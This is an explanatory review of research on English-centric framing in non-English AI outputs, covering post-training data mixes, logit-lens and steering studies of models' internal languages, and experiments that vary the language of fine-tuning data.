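# English-centric framing in AI outputs in other languages: how training on English may cause it and how to detect it

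## What English-centric framing is and how it could cross languages

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models as assistants in many languages, such as Korean, Spanish and Estonian, but developers teach most of them to behave as assistants with examples and ratings that are largely in English. A possible side effect is English-centric framing, where an answer in another language treats the facts, norms, authorities or priorities usual in English-language sources as the default, although its readers would expect different ones. This can happen even when the grammar is flawless.

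### How developers build an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may reply, or it may add more questions of the same kind.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on prompts paired with the answers they want, and it learns to produce similar answers. Next, annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers can use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the assistant on the rated pairs without a separate reward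 model.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents a current pipeline of this kind for two Swiss public models. The smaller model processed about 19 trillion tokens (word pieces, plus coded images and sound) by the end of pretraining, then roughly 159 billion in SFT, less than one percent as many. The next stages were, in order, training on automatically checkable tasks such as mathematics, DPO, and a final stage based on a published charter of principles. About 26 percent of the 3.7 million text examples for SFT came from multilingual collections. Other open mixtures have far less multilingual data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that English makes up 99.3 percent of SmolTalk, an open fine-tuning dataset. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training in general as still predominantly English-centric.

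The main reason is cost. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings on 40,476 pairs of answers from more than 6,400 people. Three to five annotators rated each pair independently and wrote a short justification in English for every choice. The dataset includes 8,063 pairs in 13 languages other than English, 30 percent of them in Chinese. That is more than most earlier datasets offered, since only one of the eight general-purpose rating datasets in the paper's comparison was multilingual.

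Estonian is not among the 13 languages, so when Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two open models to it in *EstLLM*, they found no Estonian ratings to train on and used English ones from the HelpSteer3 data. Their 766,000 fine-tuning examples were mostly English too, and they filled out the Estonian share with translations and with examples that another language model had generated. A Finnish team had already found that the English HelpSteer3 ratings worked better than other English rating datasets and about as well as an English and Finnish mix. But comparable performance doesn't show whether the answers carried English assumptions.

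English supervision means example answers, labels or human ratings, written in English or translated from it, that developers use to train a model after pretraining. It works in other languages because of cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes a model's behavior in another. The extreme case is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, where the model gets no task training in the target language. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, explain it with product reviews. Developers pretrain a model on web text that includes English and Japanese, fine-tune it on English reviews with star ratings, and then apply it to Japanese reviews. They expect the model to combine its knowledge of Japanese with what it learned about judging reviews. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, extended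 the idea to reward models because multilingual ratings are hard to obtain at scale.

More than the skill may cross over. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point to the English word "foreigner" and its Japanese translation *gaijin*, which means about the same but has a more negative tone. A scorer trained on English reviews could not have learned that difference from them. Something similar could happen with whole answers. Suppose the English fine-tuning examples on taxes, schools and illness keep naming American institutions. A model could learn to name the institution responsible for the user, or to name the American one. Both rules fit the English examples equally well, and only examples from other places would distinguish them.

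### Assumptions, framings and omissions

The term framing comes from communication research. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it in terms of selection and salience. To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. A frame need not include all four. Entman's example was the cold-war frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as a problem, communist rebels as its source, atheistic aggression as the moral verdict and American support for the other side as the solution.

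Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Entman retells, 72 percent of subjects chose a program that would save 200 of 600 people from a disease. Only 22 percent chose the identical program when the description said that 400 people would die. Entman also wrote that "most frames are defined by what they omit as well as include." When testing language models, it helps to treat omission as a separate category and to add another category, assumption, for defaults that an answer takes for granted.

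The standard example of an assumption is the emergency number. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a country. When asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, a model answered "911", which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. In a clearer case, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the United States Constitution, September 17, 1787.

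Suppose someone asks in Spanish about a civil war in Central America and the answer uses the cold-war frame, in Entman's sense of framing. Every sentence could be accurate, but the reader would still get Washington's account of what the war was about, whereas readers in the region might expect land, poverty or military rule to come first.

English-centric framing can take the form of an omission, even in an answer that contains nothing foreign. For example, a user in Germany who has just lost a job might ask, in German, what to do. The reply might give sensible advice about the CV, savings and professional network but leave out prompt registration with the employment agency. Without registering promptly, the user can lose part of the unemployment benefit.

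These faults call for different checks. A fact-checker with local knowledge can catch a wrong assumption. To judge a frame, a reviewer has to compare it with how informed local readers would present the same subject. To find an omission, a reviewer has to list beforehand what a good answer would contain, because reading the answer alone won't show what is missing.

Counting American references is a poor way to measure English-centric framing. Entman similarly criticized researchers who count positive and negative statements in news stories but ignore how prominent each one is. When Mor-Lan and colleagues asked in Korean for the international dialing code, one model's output was that it depends on the location, followed by +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan. They classify the American code as a gratuitous intrusion, but it is a very mild one, since the reply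 puts Korea first.

However, "English-centric" often means "American". When Mor-Lan and colleagues asked their questions in English, answers valid for the United States appeared more often than they would in an even spread, and answers for South Africa, New Zealand and Australia appeared less often. American wording is also more common in training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that American English forms made up 76 percent of the 28.9 million occurrences counted in 21 public post-training datasets, and a majority in every dataset. Word forms are a weak proxy for content, but they give some idea of which variety of English the models learn from.

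### Faults that look similar

English-centric framing is different from mistranslation, which gets the meaning wrong, and from unnatural wording, which conveys the right meaning in words no native speaker would choose. An answer can be correctly translated and naturally worded but still English-centric, as in the Spanish "911" example. A mistranslated or awkwardly worded answer can also have content that suits the local reader. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore separate fluency from localization, which means giving different answers in different languages because the right answer differs by place.

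Plain ignorance is harder to rule out, because a model with no usable information about Spain's emergency number might also answer "911". In many cases, naming the country in the question shows whether the model has the local fact. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green, it answered "green". The model could retrieve the local fact, but asking in Japanese had not been enough to elicit it.

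They call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap, but their measurement changes both the language and whether the country is stated. It compares a model's performance on a question asked in English with the country stated to its performance on the same question asked in the local language with no country stated. A model that is worse in Bengali than in English will therefore show a gap even if it has no American default. A cleaner test keeps the language fixed and adds only the country.

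### When the same answer is right everywhere

Users often need the same answer in every language. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) contrasts the share of the human body that is water with the emergency number. The share of water is universal knowledge, so the answer should be the same in Greek as in English, and if a model has it only in English, transferring it to Greek fixes a real defect. The emergency number is what the paper calls culturally adaptive knowledge, where the concept exists everywhere but its local form varies. *MAPLE* (2026) has more questions of this second kind, such as which agency releases census figures, which grades count as primary school and which football league is the top one.

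Rewarding a model for giving matching answers across languages will help with universal questions, such as one about the body's water content, but may worsen its answers to local ones, such as one about a country's census agency. Han and colleagues found that methods for bringing languages closer together tended to have both effects.

However, the language of a question is only a rough guide to the reader's country. French is an official language in 29 countries. Spanish has many speakers in the United States, and a Spanish speaker in Texas who needs an ambulance should dial 911. Some American answers are also right elsewhere by coincidence. For example, Mor-Lan and colleagues record Indonesia's legal drinking age as 21, the same as in the United States. An American answer to a question in another language is therefore a reason to look closer. It becomes evidence of English-centric framing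 when it is wrong for most of the likely readers, or when such answers appear more often than coincidence would explain. When the country is unclear, the best reply may be to ask for it or to give answers for several countries.

### Two questions and the rival causes

To support the claim that English supervision carries English-centric framing into other languages, a study must show both that the output is English-centric and that English supervision made it so. Showing the first does not establish the second, because at least three other things could produce the same "911".

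The most obvious possible cause is English-heavy pretraining. Few developers publish the language mix of their corpora, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates it indirectly, by having models generate random text and counting the languages in it. The estimated English share is much higher than in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The method assumes that random output mirrors the training data, which the paper tests against the published figures for one model, Llama 2. If the estimate is roughly right, a strong American default could exist before fine-tuning begins. The data volumes in the Apertus pipeline make this plausible, but volume alone does not determine how a model answers, since post-training has more influence than its size would suggest.

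Text in the target language can itself carry Western content. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews work in which even monolingual Arabic models favored entities associated with the West, so English supervision cannot be the whole explanation. Later work traced part of the bias to the pretraining data and to how models split Arabic words into pieces.

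Translated training data can also carry English-centric framing. Bagheri Nezhad notes that test questions translated from English can keep English assumptions about school curricula or what counts as common knowledge, and there is no reason to expect translated training text to be different. Translations in the pretraining data are a separate cause. Translated fine-tuning examples count as English supervision, but their English content is already in Estonian or Korean, so the model can learn the framing in those languages without transferring it from English. Examples that another model generated in the target language, like some of those in the Estonian project, could pass on that model's defaults in the same way.

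Researchers can partly separate these causes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied gender and racial bias in sentiment scores, a narrower subject than framing. They compared a model pretrained and fine-tuned in one language with two multilingually pretrained models, one fine-tuned in the target language and the other in English. Multilingual pretraining explained more of the added bias overall, but English fine-tuning explained more in some cases, including gender bias in Chinese.

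Researchers can gather evidence on whether an output is English-centric by asking a model the same question in several languages, checking its summaries against local references, or comparing its answers with those of local populations. The best evidence on whether English supervision caused the framing comes from training experiments that change only the language of the examples or ratings. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show at which stage a default grew stronger, and studying a model's internals can show whether it works through English-like representations, but neither method isolates the effect of the supervision's language.

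## Studies of model internals: do models work through English?

Researchers who look inside language models often find activity that resembles English, even when the prompt is in another language. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, trace a widespread assumption that models "think" in English to findings like these. If the assumption is right, models would form the content of an answer in something like English and only convert the wording in the last layers, so English defaults could easily carry over into other languages.

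### The logit lens

A model splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the vector at any point in the stack a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

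Because the hidden state has the same length in every layer, a researcher can apply the output matrix early and see which words a middle layer favors. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. For the hidden state $h^{(j)}$ after layer $j$ and the output matrix $U$, it computes

$$z = U h^{(j)}, \qquad p^{(j)}_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

where $p^{(j)}_t$ is the probability of token $t$ if the model stopped after layer $j$. (Implementations usually rescale the hidden state first, as the model itself does before its final output.)

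*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to a small Llama 2 model. The prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth, *fleur*, without one, so the correct next token was 花 ("flower"). The last layer ranked 花 first, but earlier layers ranked the English word "flower" first, although the prompt contained no English.

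### Llama 2 and the "concept space"

Wendler and colleagues tested Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 and trained on text that was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. They gave the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters three tasks: translating a word, repeating it, and filling a gap in a sentence. For the main test, they chose 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are each a single token, so they could measure the probability of both the Chinese and English words at every layer.

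In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese version of the right word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, while that of the Chinese word spiked only in the last five layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70. German, French and Russian gave similar results.

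Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of Llama 2's hidden state points in directions that affect the word scores. In the largest model, this was only about 20 percent of the level for an ordinary output token until around layer 70, when it rose to 30 percent. The lens does not capture the rest of the hidden state, which later layers may still use. Its results therefore don't establish that Llama 2 translates the prompt into English, finds the answer and translates it back.

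They therefore propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space". A hidden state there represents the idea of a flower, together with the context and the language the answer needs. It lies near the words for flower in many languages, but nearest to the English one, because the model saw mostly English in training. The lens then shows "flower" even though the model hasn't translated anything.

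The two readings have different consequences for framing. If the model passed through the English word "foreigner", the negative tone of *gaijin* would probably disappear. A concept that merely lies near the English word could keep that tone, in directions that the lens does not detect. Wendler and colleagues did not test such cases and left the effect on model outputs to future work.

### Whole sentences and steering

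In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used a less artificial task than completing a word list. They had four newer models write 720 sentences each, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked for every word whether its English equivalent showed up in the lens readings. In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but *le* and *du* did not. Words that carry meaning, chiefly nouns and verbs, generally appeared first in English more often than grammatical words did.

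Averaged over the four languages, the English equivalent appeared for 68 percent of the words from Mixtral 8x22B and 55 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In Mandarin, the share ranged from 41 percent for Aya 23 35B, which covers 23 languages, to 71 percent for Gemma 2 27B, the least multilingual of the four models. In some languages, part of the total comes from words spelled the same as in English, such as Dutch *water*.

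The lens only reads hidden states. To find out whether they affect the output, Schut and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model is running:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma v, \qquad v = h^{(j)}(\text{love}) - h^{(j)}(\text{hate})$$

Here $v$ is the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting inputs, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. This particular vector should make the model write more about love. Schut and colleagues computed such vectors for many topics from sentences in each language. They counted an attempt as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in.

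They argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well. That doesn't quite follow, because the models were trained on far more English than anything else, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. Some of their other results fit this explanation. Vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, and blending the hidden states for one fact in two languages changed the language of the answer with little effect on its accuracy. In any case, getting a model to use the word "animal" in a French sentence is very different from changing whose point of view the sentence takes.

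### The internal language depends on the training data

The pull toward English varies between models. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models trained on different amounts of Japanese. It tested them on 166 words in four languages.

| Model | Training text | Language in the middle layers for Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens, 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
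| Swallow | Llama 2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese, 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

When LLM-jp had to answer in Chinese, Japanese words were more probable than English ones in its middle layers. When it had to answer in French, English words were more probable. The intermediate language therefore seems to be whichever well-learned language is closest to the target language, and in most models the only well-learned language is English.

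Swallow is the most useful of the three models because it is Llama 2 with extra training. Additional data equal to 5 percent of the original training volume was enough to make Japanese appear in the middle layers. The fine-tuning stage of Apertus 1.5 used more data than that, so post-training could plausibly shift the internal language as well.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on training data in the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23. In an example translation from English to Chinese, several languages were active in the model's later layers, including Japanese, which was neither source nor target. English was still the strongest, though the word being translated was English. Llama 3.1 8B showed mainly English until its final layers, and a Chinese-adapted Llama 2 showed mainly Chinese.

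Two other projects changed the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the ratio of English to other languages and found that models can form shared representations even when English does not dominate the training text. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared a model trained only on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) with one trained on ordinary multilingual text. On a Chinese gap-filling task, the model trained only on parallel text generally had more English in its late layers.

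Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used a different method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, breaking the model's activity down into features, internal patterns that represent recognizable concepts. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

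This is good evidence against a literal translation step, at least for that kind of question. But a concept can be shared across languages and still have American content. Suppose a model has one shared concept of an emergency number, and 911 is the number most strongly tied to it. The model would then default to 911 in every language, even with no English words in its middle layers. A test using "small" and "large" cannot reveal this problem, because the relationship between them is the same everywhere.

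### How reliable the readings are

The logit lens assumes that the output matrix, which the model uses only after its last layer, also gives meaningful results at earlier layers. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the results depend on this assumption by applying several methods to the same hidden states. One was the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its hidden state better predicts the last layer's. Another method, which doesn't use words, learns where hidden states for each language tend to cluster and then identifies which cluster a new state falls into.

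The raw logit lens showed the most English. In Llama 3.1, for example, it still gave a strong English signal in layers where the clustering method already favored the language of the task. The tuned lens also showed less English than the raw lens, but it may show too little. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because it is trained to match the model's final, non-English prediction, which could remove the signal they were looking for. There is no known right answer to check these methods against, and Bayazit and colleagues do not claim to know which is closest to the truth.

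However, the English found in the middle layers is probably more than an artifact of the lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the lens with patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. Both methods suggest that the middle layers first favor English and other widely used Latin-script languages. On prompts going from English to Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from about 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. This seems to conflict with the finding by Schut and colleagues that models mostly produce function words without going through English, although the two studies used different prompts and measurements.

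There is little evidence on whether a model's internal language affects the quality of its answers. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) reports an attempt to disturb the internal language by padding questions with long passages about Japan, China or the English-speaking world. The researchers measured how consistently each model kept to one internal language and how often it answered correctly, and they expected more consistent models to do better. On questions about geography and culture, the correlation between instability and accuracy ranged from −0.97 for LLM-jp-3 to 0.98 for Gemma 3, both with English questions and English padding. They conclude that a consistent internal language is not always necessary. This conclusion is hard to judge because each correlation rests on five data points and Qwen2.5 got almost none of the Japanese questions right.

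### Knowledge that is present but not used

In the orange pumpkin example, GPT-4o had local knowledge but did not use it. Steering is one way to test whether such knowledge can be drawn out. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) used it to try to make Google's Gemma 3 12B answer English prompts as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

Manev compared several methods on facts where several answers can be valid, such as the nationality of a person with two citizenships. The simplest was a persona prompt, which told the model to take the perspective of someone from the target population. Another was steering, with vectors built from pairs of answers, one more typical of the model's replies in English and the other of its replies in the target language. Manev also used DPO to train adapters (small add-on sets of weights), mostly on the same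 pairs.

On those facts, every method moved the answers toward the target language in at least eight of nine comparisons. Steering needed a search over 48 layers and 15 strengths, and late layers worked best for German and Spanish. It also did the most damage outside those facts. One Bulgarian steering vector worsened the results for 182 ordinary subjects and improved them for 36.

The methods differed much more on a wider test of 50 everyday scenarios per target language, all written in English with multiple-choice answers. Gemma chose the option typical of the target culture 32.7 percent of the time without any intervention, 86.0 percent with the persona prompt, 33.3 percent with steering, and 32.7 percent with the adapter.

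Manev concludes that the inconsistency between languages is at least partly a selection problem. The model has much of the relevant knowledge but usually selects something else when prompted in English. The jump to 86 percent shows that Gemma can recognize the German or Bulgarian option, but not that it would give German users good answers. The persona prompt practically reveals which option to pick, so a model that knew only stereotypes could do well. The experiment also tests whether English prompts can elicit German or Bulgarian answers, whereas the usual worry is that German prompts get English-centric ones.

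Steering may have failed on the scenarios because the vectors were derived from a narrow set of facts. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) instead used internal features that represent cultural concepts. When prompts did not specify a culture, the output tended to be close to Anglophone prototypes. Adjusting the features introduced rarer local concepts and often made the text more faithful to the culture.

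Local knowledge can also get lost in the last stage of producing an answer. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) traced knowledge of mythology through 18 open models, using a standard index of folktale motifs to get comparable items for different cultures. In some cases the hidden states contained a strong signal for the right answer, but neither the logit lens nor the output showed it. The paper attributes this failure to the conversion of hidden states into words. Earlier work had found cultural bias in the hidden states themselves, where less-documented cultures were entangled with dominant ones. Both problems could occur in the same model.

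### From English-like states to English-centric framing

English-like hidden states could produce English-centric framing only if they carried content specific to English-speaking countries and the later layers kept that content. A hidden state that resembles the English word "flower" need not carry any such content, since flowers are not specific to those countries. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found signs of an English-centered pathway in models solving mathematics problems, but the right answers to those problems are the same in every language, so the finding does not show that the pathway causes English-centric framing.

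Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing both conditions. They asked their three models, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan. It starts in April, but Llama 2's middle layers favored September, the usual month in the United States. At least in this example, then, the English-like states carried American content. Llama 2 still answered April because its later layers corrected the month, so a researcher who looked only at the middle layers would have predicted the wrong answer. September appeared in only one layer of Swallow and in no layer of LLM-jp.

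Later layers do not always make the right answer more likely. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) tracked the likelihood of multiple-choice answers across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Answers that match a stereotype of the prompt's language, such as Mexican answers to a Spanish prompt, became much more likely in the later layers. The model also had a marked bias toward the United States.

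More generally, information that researchers can read from a layer may not influence the answer there. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, measured both readability and influence for social stereotypes in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In Llama 3.1 8B, stereotype information was easiest to read at layer 15, but the estimated influence of the hidden state on the answer peaked at the final layer. Across three models, the distance between the two peaks was 36 to 53 percent of the model's depth.

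None of these studies compares the framing of a finished answer or summary with what readers of the target language would expect. The work on culturally localized generation comes closest, but it examines which cultural concepts appear in a text. A text can include all the right local concepts and still present the subject from an American point of view.

There is even less evidence on fine-tuning. Most of the differences between models follow the language mix of their pretraining, so they may reflect that mix rather than English supervision. Bayazit and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They expected tuning to increase the English signal but found little systematic shift. The changes during pretraining were considerably larger.

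This counts against the idea that post-training makes a model work more through English, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Post-training could still change what the answers say. For example, a model could learn to name American institutions without its middle layers showing any more English than before.

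## Experiments that change the language of the training examples

If two models differ only in the language of their fine-tuning data, any systematic difference in their answers must come from that data. Researchers have rarely managed to change only the language, because examples from another country usually also differ in subject, quality and quantity.

### Separating pretraining from supervision

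Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the two main causes. They trained three kinds of sentiment classifiers, which score a text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

| System | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Target language | 200,000 Amazon reviews in the target language |
| Multilingual with local supervision | Many languages | The same 200,000 reviews |
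| Multilingual with English supervision | Many languages | About 2.2 million Amazon reviews in English |

All three systems use versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model that suits classification better than writing. The monolingual system and the locally supervised multilingual system have the same fine-tuning data, so a difference between them suggests an effect of multilingual pretraining. A difference between the two multilingual systems suggests an effect of the supervision, because their pretraining is the same.

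To measure bias, the researchers used counterfactual pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the person they mention. "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating" should get the same score. Every language had a gender test. The German sentences also named immigrant groups, the Spanish ones used immigrants' first names, and the Japanese ones mentioned minorities such as Koreans and Okinawans. The overall measure is the average difference within pairs:

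$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R(s_i \mid a) - R(s_i \mid b)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the score, $s_i$ is a sentence, $a$ is the privileged group (men or the majority) and $b$ is the less privileged group. The result can range from −4 to 4, and a positive value means sentences about group $b$ get lower scores. A bias of 0.12 is equivalent to taking one point off 12 of every 100 reviews that mention group $b$.

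The English-supervised systems were at least as biased as the monolingual ones. Multilingual pretraining was usually the larger cause. It had more effect than English supervision on gender bias in Japanese, German, Spanish and English, and it greatly increased anti-immigrant bias in German. English supervision had more effect on anti-immigrant bias in Spanish and gender bias in Chinese. The average bias in Chinese shows only part of the problem. The monolingual and English-supervised systems had averages of similar size but opposite sign, and the English-supervised system often moved from one end of the scale to the other when only the gender changed. In German, English supervision undid some of the bias that multilingual pretraining had added.

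The English-supervised system also had about ten times more fine-tuning data, so the comparison meant to isolate the language of supervision also changes the amount of data. The English tests partly check whether this matters. In those tests, both multilingual systems had learned from English reviews and differed only in how many and which ones, and this difference affected gender bias less than the switch to multilingual pretraining did. The extra data could still have affected the results in Chinese or Spanish.

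A sentiment score is also very different from framing, because a classifier can't leave out a local institution or present a war from Washington's point of view. Some of what crossed between languages was probably not cultural. Multilingual pretraining raised gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese, where grammar marks gender weakly, and lowered it in Spanish and German, where adjectives or articles agree with the noun's gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this pattern from grammar alone.

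### The transfer-localization plane

Han and colleagues studied a modern text-generating model and measured something closer to an English-centric assumption. They evaluated each training method by its effect on two kinds of knowledge, relative to the original model:

$$\text{transfer} = \Delta\,\text{accuracy on universal questions}$$
$$\text{localization} = \Delta\,\text{accuracy on local questions}$$

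The paper's transfer-localization plane plots how well a method spreads general knowledge across languages against how well it gives local answers. A method that improves both appears in the upper right. One that spreads general knowledge but worsens local answers appears in the upper left, and the paper calls that loss "cultural erasure".

For universal questions, the researchers used Global MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions per language on academic and professional subjects. For local questions, they used BLEnD, which covers everyday life in different regions. BLEnD's questions normally name the place, so the researchers had another model delete phrases such as "in Greece". The language was then the only clue to which country's answer was right. The six test languages were Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. BLEnD links Spanish and Korean each to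 more than one region, so the researchers chose Spain and South Korea. The Arabic questions were about Algeria.

The starting point was the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The training examples came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. Han and colleagues took 6,000 English prompts with their answers and had Google Translate put them into all six languages. They then compared four methods:

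- *Multilingual instruction tuning* is ordinary SFT on the translated examples.
- *MidAlign* alternates SFT with a second objective, which makes the hidden states of a sentence and its translation more alike at layer 24 of 48.
- *Cross-lingual optimization* (CLO) adapts DPO. For a Korean prompt, it rewards the Korean answer over the English version of the same answer, and for an English prompt it does the reverse.
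- *English steering* involves no training and shifts the hidden states toward English while the model runs.

The original model answered 58.9 percent of the Global MMLU questions and 47.6 percent of the BLEnD questions correctly. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Method | Transfer (Global MMLU) | Localization (BLEnD) |
|---|---|---|
| English steering | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | +0.9 | −0.7 |
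| MidAlign | +2.3 | −2.7 |
| CLO | +1.9 | −3.4 |

The losses varied widely by language. CLO lowered scores by 7.2 points in Arabic but only 0.7 in Chinese, and MidAlign lowered them by 6.1 in Greek but only 0.2 in Spanish. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered scores by 0.1 to 1.5 points in every language. These effects are small, but each BLEnD test had at least 18,000 questions, so the larger ones are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

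A lower BLEnD score could mean only that the model became worse at such questions. Han and colleagues therefore looked at the roughly 40 percent of questions that offered an answer associated with the United States or Britain. Under all three training methods, the model chose that answer more often for prompts in other languages as training went on. This is the most direct evidence here that training on translated English examples can make a model's output more English-centric.

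### English content or alignment itself?

It's less clear which aspect of the training was responsible. The translated examples could have carried American and British content into the other languages. Or, regardless of what the examples contained, the training could have taught the model to treat all languages alike, which would make the language of a question a weaker clue to the reader's country.

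The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no condition with answers that native speakers wrote in their own languages. All the instruction data came from English, although OpenAssistant also contains conversations that people wrote in other languages, with a large share in Spanish. A model trained on original Spanish answers would have been a natural comparison.

English steering uses no example answers, yet it reduced localization almost as much as instruction tuning did, so a reduction of that size doesn't require English content in the training examples. CLO and instruction tuning used the same translated material, but CLO reduced localization more than four times as much, which suggests that the training objective matters more than the content. However, Han and colleagues trained CLO and MidAlign with a peak learning rate ten times higher than for instruction tuning.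 Each update could therefore change the model much more, which may explain some of the extra reduction.

To test whether the local knowledge was gone or only suppressed, they also built a second steering vector from pairs of BLEnD questions with and without the place name. Adding this vector is meant to do much the same thing as naming the country. The English vector improved universal answers most at layer 20, while the local vector improved local answers most at layer 28. In the deeper layers the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so shifting the hidden state along one hardly moves it along the other.

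Their proposed remedy, surgical steering, applies the English vector at layer 20 and the local one at layer 28. It raised the original model's accuracy from 47.6 to 55.4 percent on BLEnD and from 58.9 to 59.4 percent on Global MMLU. The local vector alone produced nearly all of the BLEnD gain, raising accuracy to 55.3 percent, and raised Global MMLU accuracy to 59.2 percent.

After CLO training, surgical steering raised BLEnD accuracy from 44.3 to 50.9 percent, so the model had kept a good deal of local knowledge that it was not using. Because 50.9 is still below 55.4, Han and colleagues conclude that training had irrevocably erased some cultural nuance. But they tested only one kind of vector at one strength, which is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. A fair test would also name the country in the prompt and check whether the trained model still got fewer answers right.

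### Holding the content fixed

A different design keeps the meaning of the training text and changes only its language. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, did this with parallel texts from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran. They fine-tuned mT5, a small multilingual model, on each text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They then tested it in 13 languages on 237 fill-in-the-blank statements based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. For example, the model had to choose whether doing interesting work is "important" or "unimportant".

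Training on just 2,000 sentences changed between 7 and 35 percent of answers when the sentences came from the Wikipedia text, and between 9 and 43 percent when they came from the religious texts. But for a given test language, mostly the same answers changed regardless of the training language. On average, only 14 percent of the changes were unique to one training language. Choenni and colleagues attribute those changes to the language itself, although some may be ordinary variation between training runs.

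The training language did sometimes affect the direction of change. After training on the Bible in Farsi, for example, the model's answers in many test languages shifted in a different direction than they did after training on it in the other three languages. Training in different languages could also produce the same shift, but when the researchers traced a shared shift back to the most influential sentences in each language, fewer than 5 percent were translations of one another. They infer that the text's meaning may not be the main cause of the shifts.

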